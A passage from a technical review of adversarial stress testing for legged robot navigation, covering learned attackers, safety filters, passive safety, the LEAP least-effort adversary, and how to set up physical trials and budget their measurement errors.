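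Shi and colleagues also compared the search with other ways of testing a simpler walking controller in simulation. Four standard kinds of push test, with forces of up to 100 N along each axis, produced no falls in a thousand trials, whereas the trained attacker made the robot fall every time. The researchers then gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the same robot with a joystick that controlled pushes and some of the velocity commands. Three succeeded, and the best of them took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an attacker restricted to roughly what a person could see and do. People who test a robot by stepping in front of it or prodding it with a stick may likewise miss weaknesses that a search would find.

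As in the driving study, the choice of score mattered. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for lowering the robot's training reward, the robot didn't fall. That reward mostly measures how well the robot follows its commands, so the attacker could score well by making it walk badly without making it fall. The attacks succeeded when the attacker lost points for every moment the robot stayed up and gained points for tilting or shaking the robot or overloading its joints.

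### Fixed levels of stress for a humanoid

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, also ran the actual safety software, but they set the difficulty by hand rather than searching for the worst case. They compared six safety filters on a task from SPARK, a benchmark for software that keeps humanoid robots from hitting things. In the task, a simulated Unitree G1 has to bring its hands to moving or fixed goals among stationary obstacles. One filter uses a control barrier function. The potential field method (PFM) adds a virtual force that repels the robot from obstacles, and the sliding mode algorithm (SMA) reacts as the robot reaches the safety boundary. The other three are the safe set algorithm (SSA) and two filters labelled RSSA and RSSS.

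In the standard task, over three runs per filter, PFM brought the arms closest to their goals but spent the most time steps in collision. SMA had the fewest collision steps. Ghosh and colleagues then varied the number of obstacles for four of these filters and one more, labelled SSS:

| Filter | Collision steps with 5 / 15 / 30 obstacles | Arm-to-goal distance with 5 / 15 / 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
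| Control barrier function | 0 / 35 / 106 | 0.046 / 0.060 / 0.091 |
| PFM | 0 / 258 / 646 | 0.062 / 0.079 / 0.143 |
| SMA | 0 / 168 / 96 | 0.048 / 0.050 / 0.068 |
| SSS | 0 / 164 / 136 | 0.047 / 0.058 / 0.093 |
| SSA | 166 / 314 / 294 | 0.047 / 0.050 / 0.074 |

PFM lost its advantage in reaching the goal. It was the furthest from the goal at all three levels, and with 30 obstacles it had by far the most collision steps. The control barrier function had the fewest collision steps with 15 obstacles, and SMA had the fewest with 30.

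Next they added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, to the distances that the filters received. The noise sharply increased PFM's collision steps and goal error at low and medium levels, while the control barrier function and SSS stayed fairly stable. Delaying the obstacle data by up to ten simulation steps changed the order again. PFM had the fewest collision steps and SSA the most at the longest delay.

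These rankings are provisional. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the particular layouts matter a lot, and Ghosh and colleagues could do only a few runs because each took hours. The count also measures time in collision, so one long touch can add more to it than several short ones. The noise was random, so a search for the most damaging sequence of errors might have produced worse results at the same noise level, as searching did for pushes in Shi and colleagues' work.

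### Failures that belong to one program

The strongest reason to run the actual controller is that some failures have little to do with the robot's physical limits. With the older ANYmal program, the robot had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. Sometimes it entered a gap and came so close to an obstacle that the protection layer stopped it. Other times it avoided a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. A controller-agnostic test could easily miss this overcaution.

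ANYbotics then used the search for six months while developing its next release. In a survey of eight of its engineers, all rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and one said they wouldn't release new navigation software without it. But only three of the eight had used it themselves, and the company keeps the test results confidential.

Tests designed to defeat one program are a poor measure of others, as the two ANYmal programs showed. *FutureRay* (2026) instead compares nine navigation methods for simulated quadrupeds in the same 60 scenes, where the obstacles follow fixed movements whatever the robot does. This makes the comparison fairer, but nobody has looked for the movements that any particular method would handle badly.

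The results also go out of date. Shi and colleagues retrained their main controller with the attacks mixed into 5% of its practice, after which a newly trained attacker couldn't topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The original results now apply only to the old version. A failed new attack doesn't show that the software is sound either, because each search tends to settle on one way of causing a fall. In another of their simulations, a robot retrained to withstand pushes towards one side still fell when a second attacker pushed it towards the other. A developer therefore has to search again after each substantial change. The developer can still rerun the old tests to check that a fault hasn't come back. Earlier versions of the controller may also help, since *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* cites a method that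 uses earlier versions of a trained agent to help find failures in the final one.

### From the simulator to a real robot

A search can find failures caused by errors in the simulator as easily as failures caused by faults in the robot, so someone has to check its findings on hardware. The ANYbotics engineers were not very worried about this for navigation, but they said the simulation differed from real sites in its sensor noise, moving objects and overly neat obstacle shapes.

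No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a real legged robot against an obstacle path found by such a search. Khatiri and colleagues left real-world replication for later. In hardware trials, people usually choose the obstacles' movements themselves instead of using a search. For example, *REBot* (2025) shows a Unitree Go2 quadruped dodging a stick, balls and kicks from several directions. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a wheeled robot's path in ten trials, without a collision.

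Shi and colleagues had an easier job here because they could feed false commands and readings directly into the real robot's software. With an obstacle, a vehicle or a person has to carry it along the path at the right moment. If the tester replays a fixed path and the real robot, walking at 1 m/s, runs half a second behind the simulated one, it will be half a metre from its simulated position and the obstacle may miss it. A trained policy that reacts to the robot could correct for the delay, but it would need the robot's position throughout the trial.

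## How fast and how freely the obstacle may move

The tester has to decide how fast the obstacle may go, how sharply it may turn and how close to the robot it may first appear, whether a placement rule, a search or a person chooses its path. If these limits are loose enough, the obstacle can hit any robot, so contact is not evidence of a fault, while tight enough limits let even a crude controller pass.

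### Faster or slower than the robot

In open space, an obstacle faster than the robot can always catch it. At 0.9 m/s against the robot's 0.6 m/s, an obstacle that starts 2 m away makes contact within 6.7 seconds, whichever controller is running.

This assumes that the obstacle can turn instantly. A heavy wheeled obstacle can't, and it may overshoot if the robot sidesteps late. The tester therefore has to state the obstacle's turning and acceleration limits as well as its top speed.

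A robot that is slightly faster than the obstacles isn't always safe, because several slower obstacles can surround it. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, cite a 1994 proof that a robot on a flat floor can be sure of avoiding freely moving objects only if its top speed is some multiple of theirs. They also cite a result that a robot can always avoid objects moving in straight lines at constant speed if they first appear beyond a certain distance, which depends on the objects' number, size and speed.

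At the other extreme, an obstacle may move so slowly or predictably, or give way so readily, that the robot hardly has to react. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) discusses museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. The guides' software treated moving people as stationary. The wheelchair's software assumed that people would keep a constant velocity, and it ignored any collision too far in the future. Fraichard conjectured that the robots avoided collisions only because people kept out of their way, and that they might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people. He had no data on who avoided whom, but the same doubt applies to any trial in which the obstacle gives way.

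### How close an obstacle may appear

Suppose a robot is walking at 1.0 m/s when an obstacle appears straight ahead, moving toward it at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². During the delay, the gap closes by 0.45 m at 1.5 m/s. Braking takes another 0.5 s, in which the robot and the obstacle each cover 0.25 m. If the obstacle appears less than 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 m away, the robot can't stop before contact by braking alone.

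In general, for robot speed v, obstacle speed w, delay τ and braking a,

distance needed = (v + w)τ + v²/2a + vw/a.

The obstacle's speed has a large effect on whether the robot can stop in time. This robot takes 0.8 s to stop and covers 0.55 m in that time, so the distance it needs is 0.55 m plus 0.8 s times the obstacle's speed. Doubling the obstacle's speed from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s raises that distance from 0.95 m to 1.35 m. When an obstacle appears 1.2 m away, the robot can stop in time only if the obstacle is moving at the lower speed.

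These are distances to contact. If the trial also requires 0.3 m of clearance, as the blocking trial did, the obstacle must appear at least 1.25 m away for the robot to stop before a violation. Sidestepping may help, but MacLin and colleagues limited their Spot to 0.6 m/s sideways, so it could move at most 0.3 m in the half second after it reacts.

### Inevitable collision states

Stopping in time doesn't save the robot if the obstacle keeps coming. The robot then has to back away until it is moving as fast as the obstacle. Fraichard works this out for a robot on a straight line and finds that, without a delay, it needs a gap of

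(v + w)²/2a.

In the example this is 0.56 m, compared with 0.50 m for stopping alone. The delay increases these to 1.01 m and 0.95 m.

An obstacle that appears 0.98 m away falls between the two. The robot stops after 0.8 s, 3 cm from the obstacle, and starts to reverse, but the obstacle hits it about 0.07 s later. A planner that predicts only 0.8 s ahead would find no collision, even though no motion along that line would let the robot avoid one.

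Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) gave that name to states from which every trajectory the robot could follow eventually leads to a collision. Whether a state is one of these depends on speed as well as position. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. At very low speeds, almost the only inevitable collision states are those in which the vehicle is already touching something.

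To avoid these states, a robot must account for its own braking and steering limits and for how the obstacles will move. According to Fraichard, it must also look ahead without a time limit, or at least until it reaches a safe goal. A robot that does all this doesn't need the obstacles to cooperate, but it must know their future movements.

A robot doesn't know how an adversarial obstacle will move. Bouraine and colleagues consider a cautious alternative, which is to treat the obstacle as a disc that grows at the obstacle's top speed and so covers everywhere it could have gone. On the five-by-five-metre floor of the blocking trial, the disc for an obstacle that starts in a corner and can move at 0.5 m/s covers the whole floor after about 14 seconds. Every state on the floor then counts as an inevitable collision state, so the concept no longer separates good positions from bad ones.

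The growing disc rules out any escape route that the robot fixes in advance, but a real robot can watch the obstacle and change course. So a fast robot facing one slow obstacle may be able to avoid it indefinitely.

### Being at rest when contact happens

Nobody can guarantee that a robot will never be hit, so researchers settled for a weaker guarantee. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez, Fraichard et al., 2009) defines *passive safety* as a guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. A state is passively safe if the robot has at least one way of braking that avoids contact until it has stopped. The robot only has to look ahead for as long as it takes to brake, and all it needs to know about the obstacles is an upper limit on their speed.

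The rest is up to the obstacle. Maček and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot may drive onto a railway track, as long as it has time to stop before the train hits it. They therefore define a stricter standard, *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot must also leave the other party enough time to brake. Here is what each standard means for the robot in the example, if the obstacle needs up to 0.5 s to stop:

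| Standard | What the robot must do | What it leaves to the obstacle | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inevitable collision | Always keep a way out that never ends in a collision | Nothing, provided the robot knows how it will move | 1.01 m |
| Passive safety | Be at rest before any contact | Stopping or going round the robot | 0.95 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Be at rest early enough for the obstacle to stop too | Braking in the time allowed | 1.20 m |

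Passive friendly safety needs the most room here because the robot stops instead of backing away. The definition also assumes that the obstacle may keep moving at full speed for its entire braking time, which Maček and colleagues acknowledge is conservative.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call a robot safe if it can't be to blame for a collision. They prove that models of wheeled robots meet this standard among obstacles that can move in any way below a known speed. For robots that can't see all round, they add a standard under which an obstacle that runs into the robot from behind is responsible for the collision. They also prove that robots obeying their rules can still reach waypoints and get through intersections, which matters because a robot that never moves is always passively safe.

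An adversarial obstacle doesn't try to avoid the robot. If it hits a robot that has already stopped, the trial counts as a violation, even though the robot has met the passive safety standard. To judge the robot by that standard, a tester has to record the robot's speed at contact or make the obstacle stop once the robot is at rest.

Where the obstacle comes from also matters. To be passively safe, the robot has to allow for what it can't see, so Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of its view as a possible obstacle moving at top speed. Suppose the robot in the example is approaching a screen and can see only 0.6 m ahead. If obstacles can move at up to 0.5 m/s, the robot has to slow to about 0.63 m/s. If it is still walking at 1.0 m/s when a blocker comes out from behind the screen and hits it, the test has exposed a fault in the robot. But when the tester drops the same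 blocker 0.6 m in front of the robot on an open floor, the contact only shows that the distance was too short to stop in.

A legged robot must also still be standing when it comes to rest. *Safe navigation strategies for a biped robot walking in a crowd* treats keeping balance and passive safety as one problem, because both depend on whether the robot can stop safely at some point in the future. If the robot in the example can brake at only 1 m/s² without falling, the distance it needs rises from 0.95 m to 1.45 m.

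### Separating forced violations from avoidable ones

After a violation, the tester can use the recording to check whether the robot could have avoided it. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) does this for cars. It holds the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles fixed and, at each moment, uses an optimiser to search for an evasive path that the car under test could still have followed. If none exists, the collision was already unavoidable.

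The same check would be useful in a robot trial. If the robot could have escaped until half a second before contact, the tester can investigate why it didn't. If it had no escape from the moment the obstacle appeared, it could not have passed the test.

Two of the driving study's assumptions would have to change, though. It assumes small changes of heading and speed to simplify the car's motion, but a quadruped can turn on the spot or step sideways. It also assumes that the other vehicles would have moved the same way whatever the car did, at least over a short period, but a reactive blocker responds to the robot. If the robot had swerved left, the blocker might have followed, so an apparent escape route in the recording may not have been real. The tester would therefore have to simulate the blocker's rule as well as the robot.

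### A cap at every instant or a budget for the whole run

So far the limit on the obstacle has been a top speed that it can sustain indefinitely, which makes robots cautious. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a crowd can create so many inevitable collision states that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. They accept a certain probability of collision instead. Another way to reduce this caution is to cap the obstacle's total effort, as So and colleagues do in *LEAP-CBF*.

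The adversary in their method adds a disturbance δ(t) to the normal motion, for example by making an obstacle swerve. A function ℓ gives the cost of each disturbance per second and is zero when there is none. The robot has a fixed *fallback policy*, which is what it does in an emergency. The *least-effort adversarial potential*, or LEAP, of a state x is the smallest total cost at which an adversary can make the fallback fail:

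J(x) = smallest value, over all δ, of ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(δ(t)) dt,

where T is the time of the failure. J is zero if the robot has already failed, and infinite if no disturbance can make it fail.

In the stopping example, suppose the fallback is to brake, failure is contact while the robot is still moving, and the obstacle appears 1.35 m away, approaching at its normal 0.5 m/s. By the time the robot stops, it has covered 0.55 m and the obstacle 0.40 m, which leaves 0.40 m between them. If J is measured as the obstacle's extra speed multiplied by how long it lasts, J is 0.40 m. The adversary can close the gap by adding 0.5 m/s for 0.8 s or 1.0 m/s for 0.4 s.

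To survive that lunge, a robot designed around a cap would have to allow for an extra 1.0 m/s all the time, treating the obstacle as moving at 1.5 m/s. It would then need 1.75 m instead of 1.35 m. The budget saves 0.40 m because it doesn't let the adversary sustain the lunge.

The choice of ℓ also matters. So and colleagues use either the size of the disturbance or its square. If ℓ is half the square, the total for the short lunge is twice that for the longer, gentler push, although both close the same distance. A tester who limits an obstacle by "total effort" therefore has to say how they measure effort.

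Ranking situations by J can also give a different order from ranking them by distance. A robot that has just passed a box may be close to it, but an adversary would need a lot of effort to turn the robot round and drive it into the box. In a simulation of a car near a round obstacle, So and colleagues show the same effect. LEAP rates the states in which the car is past the obstacle and heading away as the most robust. When the car is far from the obstacle, a standard measure based on the closest approach scarcely distinguishes these states from ones in which the car is heading towards it.

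J(x) is the least total effort an adversary needs to make the fallback fail from x, so if J(x) is at least B, no adversary limited to less than B can make it fail. So and colleagues use this in a safety filter that passes on the robot's normal commands while J is above B and switches to the fallback when J drops to B or below. They prove that the filter keeps the robot safe against any adversary whose total effort over the whole run stays below B, provided that J is finite and continuous.

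The proof gives a slightly stronger result. After the last moment before a failure at which J equalled B, the robot was using the fallback, so the adversary must have spent at least B from then on. Earlier pushes don't count if the robot has recovered from them. An obstacle that makes ten small lunges, with time for J to rise above B after each one, can exceed the budget for the run without breaking the guarantee.

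So and colleagues also describe a filter that tracks how much effort the adversary has used and lets J fall as the remaining budget shrinks. This allows more freedom of movement, but the robot has to measure the disturbances, and the guarantee ends once the adversary has used up its budget.

Because J is too hard to calculate exactly for realistic robots, So and colleagues estimate it with reinforcement learning. The proofs don't automatically cover this estimate. They first train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible, then train the fallback to avoid states in which failure takes little effort to cause. Finally, they retrain the adversary against the finished fallback to estimate J. One round of this was enough in all their experiments.

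### A crowd that moves faster than the robot

So and colleagues tested the idea in settings that included a simulated crowd before trying it on a real quadruped. In the crowd, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s must cross 12 m of floor among five agents that normally move at 0.9 m/s. When an agent comes within the robot's sensing range, an adversary can briefly push that agent towards the robot. A run counts as safe if there is no collision and as complete if the robot crosses the finish line.

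At full speed, the robot needs at least 20 seconds to cross. An agent that started 2 m away and chased it continuously would reach it in less than seven seconds, so no filter could pass the test if the agents could pursue freely. The task is feasible only because the pushes are brief. A report that gives the two speeds should also give the length of the pushes, which is the most important fact about the test.

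So and colleagues mainly compared LEAP with HJI, a learned filter that assumes a disturbance can stay at a fixed cap forever. They ran 200 random trials at each of many filter settings and measured safety and completion. HJI was not robust enough with a small cap and too restrictive with a large one. LEAP gave a better combination of safety and completion than every version of HJI they tried, and it needed no cap.

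The comparison favours LEAP because a budget describes short pushes much better than a permanent cap does. HJI's assumption would be right for a weak but constant push. Two other simulations suggest that LEAP's advantage isn't limited to brief shoves. In one, a car that can't slow down has to steer round an obstacle despite steering errors that each last about half a second. Among filter settings that were at least 95% safe, LEAP's reached the goal fastest as the errors grew. In the other, six agents swap places while their motors lag behind their commands, which didn't happen in training. HJI was competitive at moderate lags but became much worse at longer ones, while LEAP kept the best balance of safety and progress.

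## How a physical trial is built, run and recorded

In a laboratory, a person or machine has to keep the obstacle within the speed cap that a simulation enforces with one line of code. The tester also has to measure positions accurately enough to tell a near miss from a violation.

### The floor and its marks

The tester first marks out a coordinate system on a flat, clear floor to define the positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles. A one-metre grid on a five-by-five-metre floor, as in the blocking trial, has 36 points where a blocker can stand. The tester can also use the marks to check the tracking system by standing the robot on a known mark, comparing the system's reading with the true coordinates, and repeating this in each corner.

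The edges of the floor can affect the result. A robot that backs away from a blocker at 0.6 m/s crosses five metres in just over eight seconds and reaches a wall, a net or the limit of the tracked area. If its software doesn't know about the edge, the blocker can force it into a failure there that has little to do with avoiding obstacles. The tester can treat the edge as a forbidden region and include it in the safety margin h, or end the run when the robot reaches it.

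Floor marks can also provide a cheap way to measure a vehicle's motion. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (F3265, 2017) applies to driverless factory vehicles. It requires a strip at least 4 m long, divided into 5 cm segments, beside the vehicle's path. A fixed overhead camera films the strip, the vehicle and the obstacle together at about 30 frames per second, so the tester can read the vehicle's position and speed from the video. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers one segment per frame. A 1 cm reading error changes a speed measured over one frame by 0.3 m/s, but one measured over ten frames by only 0.03 m/s.

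Legs make this method less accurate because they hold the body well above the grid. Suppose the camera hangs 4 m above the floor, and the robot's back is 0.5 m up and 1.5 m to one side of the camera. The camera's line of sight past the back meets the floor 1.71 m from the point directly below the camera, so the back appears 21 cm farther out than it is. To correct for this, the tester must measure the body's height.

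### External tracking and the robot's own sensors

Most indoor laboratories use a more precise system. In camera-based motion capture, several fixed cameras track reflective markers on each machine, and software combines their views. A good system locates a marker to within a few millimetres, a hundred or more times a second. In lighthouse tracking, base stations sweep the room with infrared light. Receivers on each machine detect the sweeps, and the timing gives the machine's position.

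A tracking system can both supply positions to the robot under test and record the trial for the tester. In the drone trial, So and colleagues tracked both machines with lighthouse beacons and sent commands to both from one central computer. A robot that gets obstacle positions this way doesn't have to detect the obstacles itself, and it can receive the position of one that is hidden behind another.

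Snyder, Booker and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, instead ran all sensing and computing on board a Unitree Go1 quadruped. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected the obstacles. The robot estimated its position from the lidar and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It couldn't detect every obstacle at the start, because some were too far away or hidden behind others.

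The choice of sensors for the record matters just as much, because an error in the robot's own distance estimate can both cause a violation and hide it from the log. Suppose the robot's software places an obstacle 0.35 m away when it is really 0.25 m away. With a required clearance of 0.3 m, a log based on the robot's estimate shows h = +0.05 m, while the true value is −0.05 m.

| The robot steers by | The tester records with | What the trial can miss |
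|---|---|---|
| External tracking | External tracking | Faults in detecting obstacles and in estimating its own position |
| Its own sensors | External tracking | Sensor faults that appear only outside the laboratory |
| Its own sensors | Its own sensors | Violations that come from errors in those sensors |

A test of the whole robot works best when the robot steers using its onboard sensors and an external tracking system records the trial. But laboratories usually have even lighting and a level floor, so even this setup won't show how well the cameras work in low sun or on wet ground.

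A team without external tracking can still count contacts by eye or from video, which is reasonable when contact is the failure that matters. It can't reliably count violations that don't involve contact, because observers can't judge a clearance of 0.3 m to within a few centimetres while both machines are moving.

### What carries the obstacle

The obstacle's weight largely determines how much harm a collision can do. A 30 kg wheeled blocker moving at 1 m/s has 15 joules of kinetic energy. A palm-sized drone of about 30 g, such as the Crazyflie that So and colleagues used, has a thousandth of that at the same speed. A drone can also turn quickly and approach from any side, but it is small and airborne, so a robot that avoids it may still fail to see a person's legs or judge their width.

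A wheeled robot can closely repeat a path while carrying a tall, solid shape that cameras detect easily. The tester has to make sure that the robot under test responds to both the shape and the base. If the shape is wider than the base, a robot that detects only the base will pass too close to the shape.

The obstacle in ASTM F3265 is an upright cylinder, 7 cm across and 40 cm tall, that represents a human leg. A technician pushes it into the vehicle's path on a low cart or swings it in on a rope from overhead. The rope lets the technician stand further back, which protects them and makes the vehicle less likely to detect a person before it detects the cylinder.

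The cylinder doesn't suit most quadrupeds. If a vehicle's underside is more than 7 cm above the floor, ASTM says to fit a shroud at the front so that the cylinder can't roll underneath. A quadruped's belly is usually much higher than that, but a shroud would get in the way of its front legs. Without one, a cylinder that fell over could roll under a foot and topple the robot, and the trial would then measure balance instead of how the robot handles obstacles.

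A soft dummy reduces damage to both the robot and itself, but it creates measurement problems. Dark foam may reflect little laser light, and a dummy that bends when touched can make the moment of contact hard to see. Before the trial, the tester should check that the robot detects the dummy about as well as it detects the real obstacle the dummy represents.

People make convincing obstacles because they can react immediately and move in ways nobody programmed. But they also get tired, flinch and vary from one run to the next. A person who expects to be hit may slow down just before the hardest moment for the robot, so the tester has to track the person's movements as carefully as the robot's.

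### From the chosen position to the actual one

When software controls the obstacle, the tracking system measures the robot's position, a computer chooses the obstacle's next move, a radio sends the command, and the motors respond. If these steps take 0.2 s in total, a robot walking at 1.0 m/s moves 0.2 m before the obstacle begins to react.

Travel time can matter much more. A blocker that moves at 0.5 m/s needs two seconds to reach a grid point one metre away. The robot can walk two metres in that time, so the blocker may reach the hardest point for a cell that the robot has already left. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that their placement rule, as stated, can't account for limits on the obstacles' motion. They suggest adding the obstacles' current positions to the state x and having the rule choose how the obstacles move from there. The tester would then choose among moves that the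 blockers can make.

An obstacle that arrives late can still cause a violation. If the robot sidesteps to avoid the obstacle's expected path, the obstacle may end up where the robot has moved. The violation would be real, even though the tester couldn't have predicted it from the placement rule. The tester therefore needs to record where the obstacle actually was as well as where the software sent it.

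A person pushing a cart has a similar delay. In F3265, the technician may insert the cylinder once the vehicle crosses a start line at test speed. A light beam across the path detects the vehicle and switches on a lamp in view of the camera. A second beam, along the edge of the zone where the vehicle's sensors trigger a stop, does the same for the cylinder. A technician can't push the cart identically every time, but the lamps in each video show when the vehicle and the cylinder arrived.

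### Starting, stopping and resetting

Small differences at the start can grow during a run. A robot that sets off 2° from the intended direction and walks straight will be 0.35 m off course after 10 m, enough to exceed a 0.3 m clearance. ASTM therefore requires every repetition to start from the same position and in the same direction, checked without the vehicle's own sensors. In one suggested method, a bar on the rear bumper points to a mark on the floor, and a camera on the vehicle is then lined up with two posts about 5 m and 10 m away. Tape lines also work if they give at least two alignment points, as far apart as possible.

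The tester may also want to control where a legged robot is in its stride when the obstacle appears. The robot may respond differently if a foot is just leaving the ground than it would half a step later. Starting from a standstill with all four feet down removes some of this variation, but small differences in each step can bring it back by the time the robot meets the obstacle.

F3265 begins with an easier test, in which the vehicle approaches a stationary cylinder five times at half its rated speed and five times at full speed, and the tester checks that it stops before contact. A quadruped trial could begin the same way, because if the robot sometimes hits a stationary obstacle, later contacts with a moving one don't show that movement was the cause.

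The supervisor announces the number of repetitions before the test, and the operator can't withdraw after agreeing to proceed. These rules make it harder to drop a bad run or to stop after a good one. ASTM also lets the person who programs the vehicle make practice runs first. This is sensible for checking equipment, but a team could use the practice to tune the robot to one obstacle.

Every run needs a rule for when it ends. In the trials by So and colleagues, the quadruped had 30 seconds, and they measured how far it still was from its last waypoint. A run can also end with contact, a fall, arrival at the goal or a person pressing the emergency stop. The tester should record which one occurred, because a run stopped early by a person doesn't count as clean. ASTM has the camera keep recording for at least five seconds after the vehicle stops or passes the point where the cylinder enters.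 Those seconds may matter even more for a legged robot, since it can stumble after the obstacle has gone.

A manual emergency stop gives limited protection. If a person takes 0.3 s to react and the two machines are closing at 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.45 m before the person presses the button. Cutting motor power also makes many legged robots collapse. An automatic limit on the obstacle's motion acts faster and leaves the robot standing.

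That limit must still allow the violation that the trial is meant to find. If the required clearance is 0.3 m, an obstacle that always stops 0.4 m away can't cause a violation by advancing. One that stops 0.15 m away can cause a violation of up to 0.15 m and still leave a gap. Defining failure by clearance therefore lets a team look for violations without planning to hit the robot. A collision is still possible, because the robot may walk into the stopped obstacle.

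ASTM requires a written safety plan for the particular vehicle and test, with instructions for what to do if something goes wrong. Everyone involved has to hear it before the test begins.

### Recording the safety margin

The tester calculates h from positions recorded at intervals. If the robot and obstacle close at 1.5 m/s and the log has ten entries a second, the distance between them can shrink by 0.15 m from one entry to the next, which is half of a 0.3 m clearance.

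How much the log misses depends on what happens after the obstacle gets close. If the run ends at contact, the last entry can show a gap of up to 0.15 m. If the two machines move apart again no faster than they came together, some entry always falls within half an interval of the closest moment, so the log overstates the smallest margin by at most 0.075 m. For two neighbouring entries h₁ and h₂, with the distance changing at no more than v and a time Δt between them,

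lowest possible margin between the entries = (h₁ + h₂ − vΔt)/2.

If two neighbouring entries are both +0.05 m in a log with ten entries a second, the margin between them could have fallen as low as (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.15)/2 = −0.025 m. That would be a violation of 2.5 cm, even though both recorded values are positive. To rule out a violation, each pair of neighbouring entries must add up to at least 0.15 m. With a hundred entries a second, a sum of 0.015 m is enough.

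The logging error is smaller when an obstacle passes to one side. If the obstacle moves in a straight line at a relative speed of 1.5 m/s and comes within 0.295 m, the closest distance recorded at ten samples per second will be 0.304 m at worst. A 5 mm violation can still be recorded as a pass, but the error is only about 1 cm, compared with 7.5 cm for a direct lunge, which therefore needs the fastest logging.

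Clock differences add a separate error. If two devices record the robot and the obstacle, a log entry may combine their positions from different moments. If the obstacle's entries are 50 milliseconds late and it is moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the logged distance between them is 2.5 cm too large. If the robot's entries are late by the same amount instead and it is walking at 1.0 m/s, the error is 5 cm. These errors occur even when a blocker follows the robot at a constant distance, because both machines are still moving relative to the floor.

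Filming both machines with one camera avoids this problem. Under F3265, the tester also checks the camera by filming a timer for at least ten seconds and counting the frames. The average frame rate must be within 5% of the selected rate, and no single second may be more than 10% off. If a trial uses separate devices, the tester can line up their records using an event that appears in both, such as a sharp tap on the robot. Doing this at the start and the end also shows whether the clocks have drifted apart.

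The remaining problem is that a tracking system follows points, not the outlines of robots and obstacles. In the blocking trial, h was the distance between two points on the floor minus 0.3 m. The front of a Spot is about 0.55 m from its centre, so under the same formula it could touch a very thin pole while h was still +0.25 m.

To measure the gap between surfaces, the tester needs each machine's outline and heading. An error of 5° in the robot's heading shifts the calculated position of a point 0.55 m from its centre by 4.8 cm. To include the feet, the tester can add markers to the legs or draw a larger outline that covers every normal foot position, though the larger outline will produce some false violations.

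The table gives the sum of the largest errors from these causes for two recording set-ups. The closing speed between the robot and the obstacle is 1.5 m/s, and the obstacle itself moves at 0.5 m/s.

| Source of error | 10 entries a second, 50 ms clock offset, 5° heading error | 100 entries a second, 5 ms clock offset, 1° heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between entries | 7.5 cm | 0.75 cm |
| Late obstacle entries | 2.5 cm | 0.25 cm |
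| Heading, at a point 0.55 m from the centre | 4.8 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Largest total | 14.8 cm | 2.0 cm |

A trial that claims to examine the worst case has to allow for all the errors reaching their maximum together in the same direction, even though this will rarely happen. A smallest recorded margin of +10 cm therefore establishes that the robot kept its distance only with the faster set-up, and only if the tracked positions are accurate to within a few centimetres. Akella and colleagues name neither the tracking system nor the logging rate for the blocking trial, so readers can't calculate the total possible error in its results.

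A useful data file therefore records more than h. Another researcher can use the measured positions and headings of both machines to recalculate the margin for a different clearance or outline. The commands sent to each machine help distinguish a late decision from a slow physical response. The researcher can also use the robot's estimate of the obstacle's position to check whether the robot misjudged the distance or judged it correctly and still came too close. ASTM's test form adds details that people forget, such as the exact vehicle model, light level, temperature, humidity and floor surface.

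### Two planners on seven layouts

Snyder and colleagues set up seven layouts of stationary cylinders, and the Go1 had to walk 10 m through each. They ran each of two planners three times per layout, for 21 runs per planner. Repeating a layout shows how much the result varies from run to run, and using several layouts helps reveal whether it depends on where the obstacles are.

One planner used A*, a standard method for finding a short route on a map. It replanned once a second, sent commands four times a second, and added a 0.25 m margin around each obstacle to allow for the robot's size. The other planner added a correction layer to A*. This layer measures the difference between where the robot went and where a simple model predicted it would go, and treats it as a disturbance. For the next command, it uses the correction rule that would have worked best against the disturbances so far.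 A good rule keeps the robot far from obstacles while staying close to the plan and avoiding large commands.

Snyder and colleagues counted any contact with an obstacle as a crash. There were 12 crashes with A* alone and 7 with the correction layer:

| Planner | Runs | Crashes | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 21 | 12 | 10.61 m |
| A* with correction layer | 21 | 7 | 10.59 m |

The two planners' paths were almost equally long, so the corrected planner didn't avoid crashes by taking wide detours. Neither planner had an easier set of layouts, because both faced the same seven.

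The difference could still be due to chance. Snyder and colleagues used Boschloo's exact test and found p = 0.074, meaning that a difference at least this extreme would occur about 7% of the time if the correction layer had no effect. They call this reasonable but inconclusive evidence, since it meets a 10% threshold but not the more common 5% one.

The test treats the 21 runs with each planner as independent, although the three runs through each layout of cylinders are probably more alike than runs through different layouts. Comparing the planners layout by layout would make better use of the design. For example, if four of the five extra crashes with A* happened on two layouts, the correction layer may help with only one kind of gap. Snyder and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't check this.

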